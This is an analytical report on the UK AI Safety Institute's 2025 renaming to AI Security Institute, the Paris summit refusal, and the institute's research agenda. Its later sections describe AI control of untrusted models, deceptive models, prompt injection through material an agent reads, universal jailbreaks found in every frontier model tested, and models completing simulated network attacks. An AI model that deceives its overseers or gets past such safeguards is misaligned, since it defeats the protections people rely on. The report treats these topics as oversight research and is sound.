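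The plan's recommendations on AISI were far more supportive of the existing agenda. Clifford recommended that the government "continue to support and grow" the institute, including its research on model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience. He also wanted to expand its systemic safety grants, and he called its success a growing source of British influence abroad. He thought the government should quickly clarify how it would regulate frontier models, as long as the rules preserved the trust AISI had built with companies.

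The government accepted this recommendation the same day. In its response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), it promised to consult on a law that would support economic growth by giving companies clear rules and protect the country from the "critical risks" of the most powerful future models. It did not define those risks. It repeated that it intended to make AISI a statutory body. Labour had first presented the bill as a safety measure, but the government now listed growth before protection. In his foreword, Keir Starmer, the prime minister, mentioned safety once, as something Britain had already established.

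*Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". That is fair, but the government had changed its priorities without yet cutting AISI's work. A month before the institute was renamed, the government had agreed to maintain and expand the institute's research on societal resilience.

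### What the Paris statement covered

France hosted the AI Action Summit, without "safety" in the title, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments received the closing text beforehand as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). All the EU's member states had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, as did the European Union and the African Union.

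The signatories began by calling for wider access to AI to reduce digital divides, and for AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). They also wanted innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, and AI that was sustainable "for people and the planet". Their last priority was more cooperation on international governance, largely through existing bodies such as the United Nations.

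The statement mentioned dangers mostly as the reverse of these goals. The signatories worried about inequality between countries and about a few companies dominating the market. They noted that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time, and they planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on workplaces. The only thing they explicitly called a risk of AI was its effect on "information integrity". They promised to keep addressing it but did not say how.

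The Paris statement lists "safe" and "secure" as desirable qualities of AI but does not explain what would make AI unsafe. The table compares the three summits on the risks that DSIT listed in 2023.

| Risk in DSIT's 2023 paper | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Biotechnology a special concern | Severe risk | Absent |
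| Cyberattacks | Special concern | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | Severe risk, as evasion of human oversight | Absent |
| False information | Risk that frontier AI may amplify | Only a promise on digital literacy | "Information integrity" |
| Bias and unfairness | Bias mitigation and fairness | Absent | Absent by name; human rights and gender equality listed |
| Labour market disruption | Employment mentioned as an area of use | Retraining of workers | Observatories to study effects on jobs |

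The Paris statement dealt with societal risks. It did not mention misuse or loss of control, even in other words, though Britain had put both at the centre of its own summit. The statement still included a paragraph that praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* presented the text as building on both summits.

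The Paris signatories said less about bias than the Bletchley signatories had, and more about market concentration and energy, which DSIT had either put outside its headings or not counted as a risk. They were therefore not simply returning to DSIT's societal harms.

### The British refusal

Neither Britain nor the United States signed the Paris statement on 11 February. At first neither explained why, and the French presidency said that more countries might still join. That afternoon Downing Street told reporters that the statement did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

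The government gave the BBC a fuller explanation for not signing. A spokesperson said it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but found that the text did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also reported that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, including on sustainability and cybersecurity. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that security "remains a vital part of AI's future".

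British reactions were divided. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision not to sign. Its chief executive questioned how environmental responsibility fitted with the industry's growing need for energy, and valued the chance to keep working closely with "our US partners".

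### The American refusal and Vance's speech

The United States gave no official reason. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* cited reports that the Americans had objected to the wording, including the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". Most commentators looked for an explanation in Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit earlier that day.

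Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He criticised European rules in particular and, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, wanted an international approach that would "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it". Law Gazette quoted his warning against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime".

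Vance addressed some of the subjects under the 2023 headings, but with different content. He took bias to mean ideological bias, and promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He expected AI to make workers more productive, not to replace them. He warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance and propaganda, which DSIT would have called misuse. He was much less interested in the dangers of the models themselves.

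His host, President Emmanuel Macron, disagreed, saying at the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." But France too had built the event around investment and access, and gave safety much less attention than it had received in 2023.

### Why Britain did not sign

The simplest explanation is that the British government disliked the Paris statement for the reasons it gave, and the text was indeed vague about governance. But the Seoul Declaration, which Britain had signed nine months earlier, was also vague about governance, and the government did not name a passage in the Paris text that it wanted to change.

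The complaint about national security has more substance. The Paris statement did not mention weapons or cyberattacks, which British officials had treated as central since 2023. The complaint also seems sincere, because it fits the government's other actions. The government had launched LASR in November, it signed the cybersecurity agreement in Paris, and three days after the summit it renamed AISI, citing national security and crime in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

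An omission is usually a weak reason for a government to refuse a non-binding text it mostly agrees with, because it can sign and say publicly what is missing. The British complaint was also selective. The Paris statement mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control. Britain had given both the same priority in 2023, but in February 2025 the government mentioned only security.

The third explanation is that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. The two countries refused to sign on the same day, after reports of American objections to the wording. President Trump had also just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium imports, including British ones. Two weeks later, the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the AI bill to align with his administration. Its anonymous sources spoke about the bill, not the Paris statement, but the report shows that some people in Labour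 thought American opinion was influencing AI policy that month. According to TechRepublic, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah also mentioned Vance's and Elon Musk's criticisms when she commented on the delay.

Downing Street denied that the refusal to sign was about the US. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson told the BBC, "this is about our own national interest". Law Gazette noticed that the two countries' stated reasons differed. Britain wanted the signatories to say more about the dangers of AI, at least to national security, while Vance thought that governments already worried too much. Australia, a close American ally and Five Eyes member, did sign, which suggests that US allies were not all following Washington. But it also shows that a country in Britain's position could sign, so Britain's refusal still needs explaining.

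The explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines two of them. British officials found the statement lacking on national security, but the wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington better explains why they refused outright instead of signing with a public reservation. There is no direct evidence for this second explanation, and officials may have decided before Vance spoke, since the text had been circulating for days. But if the United States had signed, it is hard to imagine Britain being the only major Western government to refuse, given that it "agreed with much" of the statement.

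## The renaming as the AI Security Institute, February 2025

Three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department, DSIT, added that the institute would not focus on bias, which ministers had included in its planned tests fifteen months earlier. The institute still covered loss of control, but DSIT left it out of the press release, and at least one journalist concluded that the institute had dropped it.

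### What was new in the announcement

In its press release of 14 February 2025, the UK government said the new name reflected AISI's focus on serious risks "with security implications". Its examples were the development of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these fall under the October 2023 heading of misuse.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team inside AISI, which would do research with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing, partly to find ways to stop abusers from making sexual images of children with AI. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised for this purpose. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that reports of AI-made abuse images found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a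 British charity, had quadrupled in a year, and that fraudsters had stolen $25 million by posing as bank officials on a video call with live deepfakes.

The founding paper of November 2023 mentions cybercrime but not fraud or child sexual abuse. The new team still fits that paper better than this omission suggests, because officials had extended AISI's scope to systems built for a single task if these could do great harm. An image generator adapted to produce child abuse images qualifies. The organisers at Bletchley Park had also put crime and online safety next to bias on the agenda of the roundtable on society. Kyle assigned crime to AISI but ruled out bias.

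The government also named the institute's security partners: the National Cyber Security Centre; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence; and LASR, the AI security laboratory that ministers had launched in November. In 2023 officials had promised to draw on "the defence and national security community" without naming anyone in it. It is unclear how much of the cooperation was new. The press release described the partnership with the defence laboratory as a future one, but ten days later Kyle told the Commons science committee that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory.

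Kyle also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". He had opened his speech by citing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as the latest example of sudden progress, and he praised American companies for leading the way in taking security risks seriously, but he did not single out any country for testing. Officials would share the results with allies and could not discuss them in public. If he meant all of the institute's tests, it would be less open than in 2024, when it published some of its scores.

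### Bias and freedom of speech

Most of the argument was about the press release's statement that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle's own wording varied. In Munich he told his audience that the institute's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, repeating that AISI "will not focus" on such issues and adding that other parts of his department dealt with them. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) said more softly that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

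The differences in wording are small, but "will not focus" announces a change, whereas the other two phrases describe how things supposedly already stood. The softest version would also leave an AISI researcher some room to test a model for bias as a sideline.

When ministers ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, only bias had been part of AISI's remit. The founding paper does not contain the phrase "freedom of speech". Its nearest topics are large disinformation campaigns, trust in institutions and "filter bubbles", which officials planned to study, and AISI had no power to restrict what anybody published. Naming the two subjects together also made bias look like a political dispute in which a government laboratory might take sides, whereas the founding paper had treated it as a measurable property of a model.

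The table compares the founding paper with the four texts of February 2025.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Press release, 14 February 2025 | Munich speech, 14 February 2025 | Letter and written statement, 24 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Planned tests | Included | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Absent | Included | Included | Included |
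| Disinformation | Planned tests | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Bias and discrimination | Planned tests | Not a focus | Not for AISI to decide | Left to other DSIT programmes |
| Freedom of speech | Absent | Not a focus | Not a subject for AISI | Not a focus |
| Loss of control | Planned tests | Absent | Included, as a possible catastrophe | Included, as risks from "the models themselves" |

None of the four 2025 texts mentions disinformation, which DSIT had counted as misuse. Kyle came closest in the press release, where he warned about people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". AISI had already left disinformation out of its misuse work in February 2024, so the omission did not start with him.

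### The claim that nothing had changed

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle went a little further in his written statement, writing that the new name matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But in the press release, officials called the institute "revitalised" and the announcement a "reset".

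Hogarth's version is easier to defend because a focus is a matter of emphasis. His team had put cybersecurity and biosecurity first before AISI existed, and the test results AISI published in 2024 left out societal impacts. The case for founding a state institute had also rested partly on national security. McKeon (2025) pointed out in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, published on the morning of the announcement, that crime and security were already part of the remit.

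McKeon also noted that the remit covered the wider effects of AI on society. The founding paper and the institute's early work are hard to square with what Kyle and Hogarth said, including the claim that such effects lay outside its focus "from the start". The paper set out plans to test for bias, and its definitions gave the evaluation of bias as an example of a measure that improves safety. The UK government's press release for the launch, which named Hogarth as chair, also mentioned testing systems for bias. Three months later Hogarth put Chris Summerfield in charge of "our societal impacts work".

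The founding paper had reserved the word "security" for the protection of AI systems themselves. By its definitions, the new team working on fraud and abuse images did safety research, and an "AI Security Institute" would have protected models from hackers. Kyle instead used the word in its everyday sense of protecting the country and its citizens from threats, and Hogarth's sentence makes sense only if he did too.

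Kyle's statement that the institute's work "won't change" is true if it means that no project stopped that week. A March 2025 copy of the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* page still listed Summerfield as a research director, used the old name in Hogarth's title, and gave the mission as understanding "the safety of advanced AI systems". The systemic safety grants also went ahead.

Kyle withdrew a commitment that AISI had done little in public to honour, apart from the tests of career advice and image generators that it had shown at Bletchley Park. The loss is therefore hard to see in a list of publications, but critics could no longer point to a government promise and ask what had become of it. The institute has kept its new name, although Computer Weekly reported that the new government of Andy Burnham had disbanded DSIT, Kyle's department. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office.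 The word "safety" has also gone from its mission, which the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page describes as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI".

### Loss of control in the 2025 texts

The first press reports made the change look larger than it was. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that AISI no longer seemed to be focused on the danger of "AI running amok". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* had the subheading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security" and described an institute devoted to cyber threats, although the press release had put chemical and biological weapons first.

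Meyer's inference was reasonable given the information he had. Fortune published his article at 12:01 a.m. British time on 14 February, before Kyle spoke, and the press release is entirely about people who use AI for harm. In Munich, however, Kyle told his audience that AISI's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". Citing the International AI Safety Report, he said that danger could come from the models themselves, without anyone directing them. He said that losing oversight and control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

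That is stronger language than DSIT used in October 2023, when it took no side on how likely loss of control was. Kyle did not estimate the likelihood either, but as a minister he warned against the danger at a defence conference, on the same day he was supposedly dropping it as a concern.

He was more reserved in the letter and the written statement. In both, he included the passage about risks from the models themselves and wrote that Britain must not ignore these risks as it deployed AI across its economy and critical infrastructure. He did not mention artificial general intelligence or use the word "catastrophic". He raised loss of control as a future risk near the end of both texts, after weapons, hacking and crime.

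Nobody in government explained why the press release omitted the risk of an AI system evading its operators. The reason may be that this risk has to be explained to the public, while fraud and child abuse do not. The institute's work still covered it. The first grant fund under the new name invited research on "oversight and control" alongside misuse and the protection of critical industries, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. In October 2025, Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects, along with cyber and chemical-biological risks and criminal misuse (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

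Labour therefore narrowed AISI's remit by dropping bias, but it kept loss of control, although the press release alone would suggest that this was dropped too. Kyle used "security" broadly enough to include an AI system that does harm without anyone telling it to.

### The Anthropic agreement

Kyle used the same press release to announce an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. He and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it the day before. It was the first deal of the government's Sovereign AI unit, which was set up to help Britain benefit from AI. The two sides agreed to explore how AI could improve public access to online government services, and planned to look at scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, and support for start-ups and universities. According to the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI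 opportunities* (2025), the agreement is voluntary, has no legal force and does not prejudge later purchases.

One paragraph of the agreement covers AISI. In it, DSIT and Anthropic promise to continue their joint research on what AI systems can do and on their "security risks". Labour markets, the subject of one of DSIT's three societal harms, come up elsewhere, under the heading of "situational awareness". Britain would draw on Anthropic's Economic Index, which Anthropic said uses anonymised conversations with Claude to follow AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The subject thus returned on the day of the renaming, but as a source of economic data and outside the institute. The index is useful because only Anthropic can see how people use Claude at work. But it covers one firm's product, and the firm has an interest in how governments see the effects.

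The minister in charge of the body that tests Anthropic's models also signed a growth partnership with the company, which raises the question of whether one minister should do both. Anthropic reported that DSIT later chose it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Nothing in these documents suggests that the partnership affected any test. AISI cannot block a release, so a company has less to gain from its goodwill than from a regulator's. But the value of AISI's reports depends on readers believing that it has no reason to favour the companies it tests.

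### The critics and the replies to them

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the fullest case against the change. Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes his statement at length. Birtwistle accepted that national security is "an essential duty of any government" and welcomed quick action on criminal misuse. But he objected that the government had promised to deal with a whole range of harms through AISI, had now explicitly excluded bias, and had not said who would take it on. He also mentioned inequality, jobs and the environment. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

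Meyer had asked the government who would now monitor bias but had received no answer when he published. Kyle gave an answer ten days later in the letter to Onwurah. He wrote that his department supported remedies for discrimination through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, and worked on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

This reply was out of date by 1 July 2025, when the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the Challenge had "recently concluded", after paying out just over £465,000 for projects in four sectors, according to Parallel Parliament. LASR had started with more than seventeen times as much funding. The Challenge did fund work on gender bias, among other things, but as ministers described them, neither it nor the assurance work involved testing frontier models for bias before release.

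Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a better answer in November 2025. He said that equality law, data protection law and sector rules already applied to AI, and that the Challenge had helped two regulators shape their guidance, as Parallel Parliament records. A bank that turns down applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. But regulators usually deal with one lender or employer at a time, while AISI could have found the same fault in a model before hundreds of firms built products on it. The disagreement is about whether such early testing is worth doing for bias as well as for weapons.

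In Munich, Kyle also argued on principle that the institute's staff were scientists and not politicians, so it was not for them to decide what counts as discrimination. That is fair, but AISI had not been deciding it. In the career test, its researchers had measured how a model's advice to a teenager with affluent parents differed from its advice to the same teenager with less affluent ones. Once researchers have measured such a difference, politicians can argue about whether it is unfair, much as they decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

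Birtwistle and Kyle both cited the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. Birtwistle cited its finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and so cause discrimination. Kyle cited its warning about the models themselves. That edition classed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions. Kyle kept loss of control, which could do the most damage, and left out bias, which has well-documented victims. One can defend that as a ranking by severity, though it is odd to cite the report on one and omit the other.

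Kyle and Birtwistle both claimed public support for their positions, but neither cited a survey. Kyle wrote that the change met "public expectations" of such a body, and Birtwistle called it out of step with what people want.

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact called the renaming "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations" in AI. He argued that if the government stopped asking what data goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms would decide that out of public view. The government did not reply to him directly. AISI was not a regulator and never had a say over training data, but its founding paper had proposed techniques for analysing that data. Dudfield's concern is therefore partly justified, because a government without those techniques is poorly placed to challenge the platforms' decisions.

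Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the American research institute AI Now, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in its armed forces and security services. She argued that such systems are a security risk because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and adversaries can extract the sensitive data on which developers may train them. She welcomed signs that AISI might look into this, but feared that superficial checks in the name of security would clear the systems too early. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

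Her reading goes beyond Kyle's announcement, which covered assessing the dual-use scientific abilities of frontier models, not weapons systems or military software. AISI had also said from the start that it would not declare any system safe. Her demand for independence is harder to answer, because Kyle signed an agreement with a developer the same day. The dangers she described, attacks on models and theft of their data, are what officials had meant by "AI security" in 2023.

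The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, criticised the renaming from the opposite side. In its *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti argued that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute", a centre for good practice in using the technology, and that this would have done more for progress than a stronger focus on "narrow AI risk". One reply is Kyle's argument, in his speech, that businesses will adopt only technology that they trust, so work on security helps adoption. He may be right, but the same reasoning applies to work on bias, since an employer also has reason to avoid a hiring tool that might discriminate against applicants.

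### The American renaming and the order of events

On 3 June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST, the federal standards agency. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) includes "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

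Americans then had much the same argument as the British. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an announcement by Chris MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, included a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

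The two institutes had similar work on weapons and cyberattacks. Both governments wanted evaluators to examine foreign models and kept testing voluntary for companies. But the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Kyle had spoken of "emerging" risks and included loss of control, which nobody could yet demonstrate. Unlike AISI, CAISI was also told to track international competition in AI and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Such regulation could one day include Britain's promised AI law.

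Kyle gave national security as the reason for the new name, while Lutnick complained that officials had used it as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States did, so American influence cannot have been a simple matter of Kyle copying Lutnick. The American change was also not purely a product of President Trump's second term. Axios (2025) noted in its report on Kyle's decision that lawmakers in Congress already wanted a new name for the US institute, and that a bipartisan bill to rename it, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, had passed its committee in 2024.

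Britain could still have been trying to please the Trump administration, even with nothing to copy. By the time Kyle spoke, Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, and Vance had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Meyer concluded that Britain was "falling into lockstep" with Trump, partly because Kyle's talk of unleashing AI for growth resembled Vance's speech. That resemblance is weak evidence, because Labour had made growth the theme of its AI plan on 13 January, a week before Trump took office. The turn to security also has British roots, in the scope note of September 2023 and in LASR.

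The phrase about freedom of speech is better evidence. Nobody had assigned AISI that subject, so ministers had no practical reason to rule it out. The denial makes most sense as a message to people who suspected safety institutes of censorship, and Vance had spoken about AI, bias and censorship in those terms three days earlier. Kyle's assurance in Munich that the tests were "not a barrier to market access" also seems aimed at American companies. But the denial could have been meant for British critics of speech regulation too, and officials may well have drafted the text before the Paris summit.

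Kyle's warning about loss of control suggests that he wanted to do more than match Washington's mood, since he could have left it out of the speech, as his press office left it out of the release. The government may have chosen its own priorities and then described them in words that Americans would like, or it may have dropped bias because Americans disliked it. The order of events is equally compatible with both explanations, and only the drafts and correspondence inside DSIT could show which is true.

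## Misuse and loss of control in the institute's research since 2025

Less than three months after Kyle renamed the institute, AISI published a research agenda that gave loss of control far more space than the government's press release had suggested. Three of the agenda's six risk areas still concerned misuse. Over the next year and a half, AISI measured rapid growth in the AI abilities that contribute to both risks. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took action against real people on the internet, causing a security incident.

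### The research agenda of 2025

In *Our Research Agenda*, which the technology trade association techUK (2025) summarised on 6 May, AISI explained that it chose to study risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a research body inside government is well placed to reduce. AISI did not relate its research areas to the 2023 headings, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

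| Area in the 2025 agenda | Subject | Nearest heading of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI that supports or carries out cyberattacks | Misuse |
| Dual-use science | Scientific skills that also have harmful uses | Misuse |
| Criminal misuse | AI used in a range of crimes | Misuse |
| Autonomous systems | Systems that act harmfully without meaningful human oversight | Loss of control |
| Societal resilience | Effects of wide use on the economy and society | Societal harms, plus the gradual handover of decisions |
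| Human influence | AI that manipulates, deceives or subtly steers people | Parts of all three |
| Safeguard analysis (solutions) | Testing and improving protections against abuse | Misuse |
| Control (solutions) | Limits on models that may not be trustworthy | Loss of control |
| Alignment (solutions) | Models that do not try to cause harm | Loss of control |

AISI's definition of misuse had broadened again since February 2024, when the institute limited it to weapons science and cyber offence. The agenda excludes bias, as Kyle had announced.

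AISI also moved part of the old loss of control heading to societal resilience, a new activity for 2025. This part was the slow route, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI. The agenda's first example under societal resilience is "widespread human overreliance on AI systems", while the autonomous systems team studies models that might get round human oversight. The International AI Safety Report separated the two in much the same way nine months later. The split makes practical sense because researchers can study overreliance through interviews and usage data, but those methods would not show whether a model can copy itself. AISI's results on "loss of control" therefore provide little evidence about the slow route.

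Two of the three solutions teams work on loss of control. The control team studies how developers can safely use a model they do not trust. The safeguards team mostly attacks models' protections to find weak points. It also works on "third-party attacks", in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Work on these attacks is close to what officials meant by "AI security" in 2023.

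Two further teams work on measurement, which matters for every risk. One checks the institute's statistics and methods. The other tries to get the best performance out of a model before AISI reports what it can do, since a poorly equipped test agent can make a dangerous model look harmless. By the time of the agenda, AISI said its agent ranked first on Cybench, a public set of cyber tasks.

### Money and the Alignment Project

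AISI described itself in the agenda as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, but gave no headcount or budget for individual research areas. The available figures are for the whole institute. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, which puts AISI's at around $80 million.

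Grants give a better idea of the balance between misuse and loss of control. UK AISI said on its careers page that it could mobilise more than £15 million in grants. Its largest sum for a single subject in these sources is for the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. New partners had brought the fund's total to £27 million when UK AISI announced the first recipients on 19 February 2026. That is more than three times the £8.5 million that Donelan promised for systemic safety in 2024, although the comparison slightly overstates the British government's spending because the £27 million includes money from the partners.

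The first aim of the institute's alignment team is to ensure that AI systems are honest as they pass human level and approach superintelligence. The team chose honesty because a deceptive system could hide the information its overseers need, and because people could use an honest one to help with further safety research without fearing sabotage.

The AISI team combines proof with experiment. It looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if a model's training has settled on a stable result, then some claim about the model, such as its honesty, must hold. Researchers then need separate evidence that real training does settle in this way. One candidate method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too complicated to check directly. A known difficulty is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an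 honest opponent would need an impractically long time to refute it. AISI was optimistic about solving this, but expected that a solution might depend on strict assumptions. It also wanted to know whether such arguments occur in practice. The guarantees are still a research aim, and no developer can yet use one to certify a model.

Within a month of its renaming, AISI published *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, which already described its solutions work as covering "misuse and loss of control". It warned that models' capabilities were growing faster than the means to contain them.

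### Biology and chemistry in the Trends Report

On 18 December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), stressed that these were "controlled tests, not real-world use".

By then, models had overtaken PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and AISI had moved on to tasks closer to laboratory work. It tested how well models could write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for experiments, and compared their performance with that of PhD-level experts. It also tested how well they could help find out why an experiment had failed. AISI reported "considerable progress" on both tasks over two years.

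The institute concluded that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This is a stronger claim than any score against experts, because a model that knows more than a professor is mainly useful to people who can already do a professor's work, and the danger DSIT described in 2023 came from people who cannot. A model's troubleshooting skill is more worrying than its expert knowledge because beginners get stuck at points that textbooks do not explain. However, an attacker with a good protocol must also obtain the materials and carry out the work, and AISI's tests do not measure how many would-be attackers could do either.

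Safeguards made some of this progress harder to exploit. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that AISI found "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's protections across many kinds of request, in every frontier model it tested. Some newer models took far more time and expertise to break. The gaps were mostly outside the areas that developers defend most heavily, such as biological misuse. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes large differences between developers and between types of misuse. Protections are thus strongest against the most severe harms and weaker against others, such as fraud.

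### The simulated network attacks of 2026

The growth in models' cyber skills is the best documented. In late 2023 models completed 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and two years later they completed 50%. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks intended for experts with more than ten years of experience. It also estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could finish without help doubled about every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and the strongest models released since then improved even faster.

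Most of these tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, each testing one skill. AISI had 95 of them by spring 2026, and leading models had been solving all the basic ones since at least February. A real attacker has to combine many skills in the right order, so the institute also built cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent must work its way through. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines. The agent starts without login details and has to reach a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

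Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step cyber-attack range, completing it in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on cybersecurity puzzles and a much larger improvement on multi-step attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same range soon afterwards. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was within the margin of error.

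| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

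Ten attempts are too few to rank the models that finished The Last Ones. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times, up from three, but part of that rise could be chance. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. Models also got further when AISI let them process more text, and even the best model's progress had not levelled off. Tests with a fixed text limit may therefore understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

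AISI concluded from GPT-5.5 that skill at cyberattacks was increasingly a by-product of general improvements in models' reasoning, programming and ability to work independently. If so, a developer cannot avoid the danger simply by not teaching a model to hack, and has to rely on safeguards and control over who gets access.

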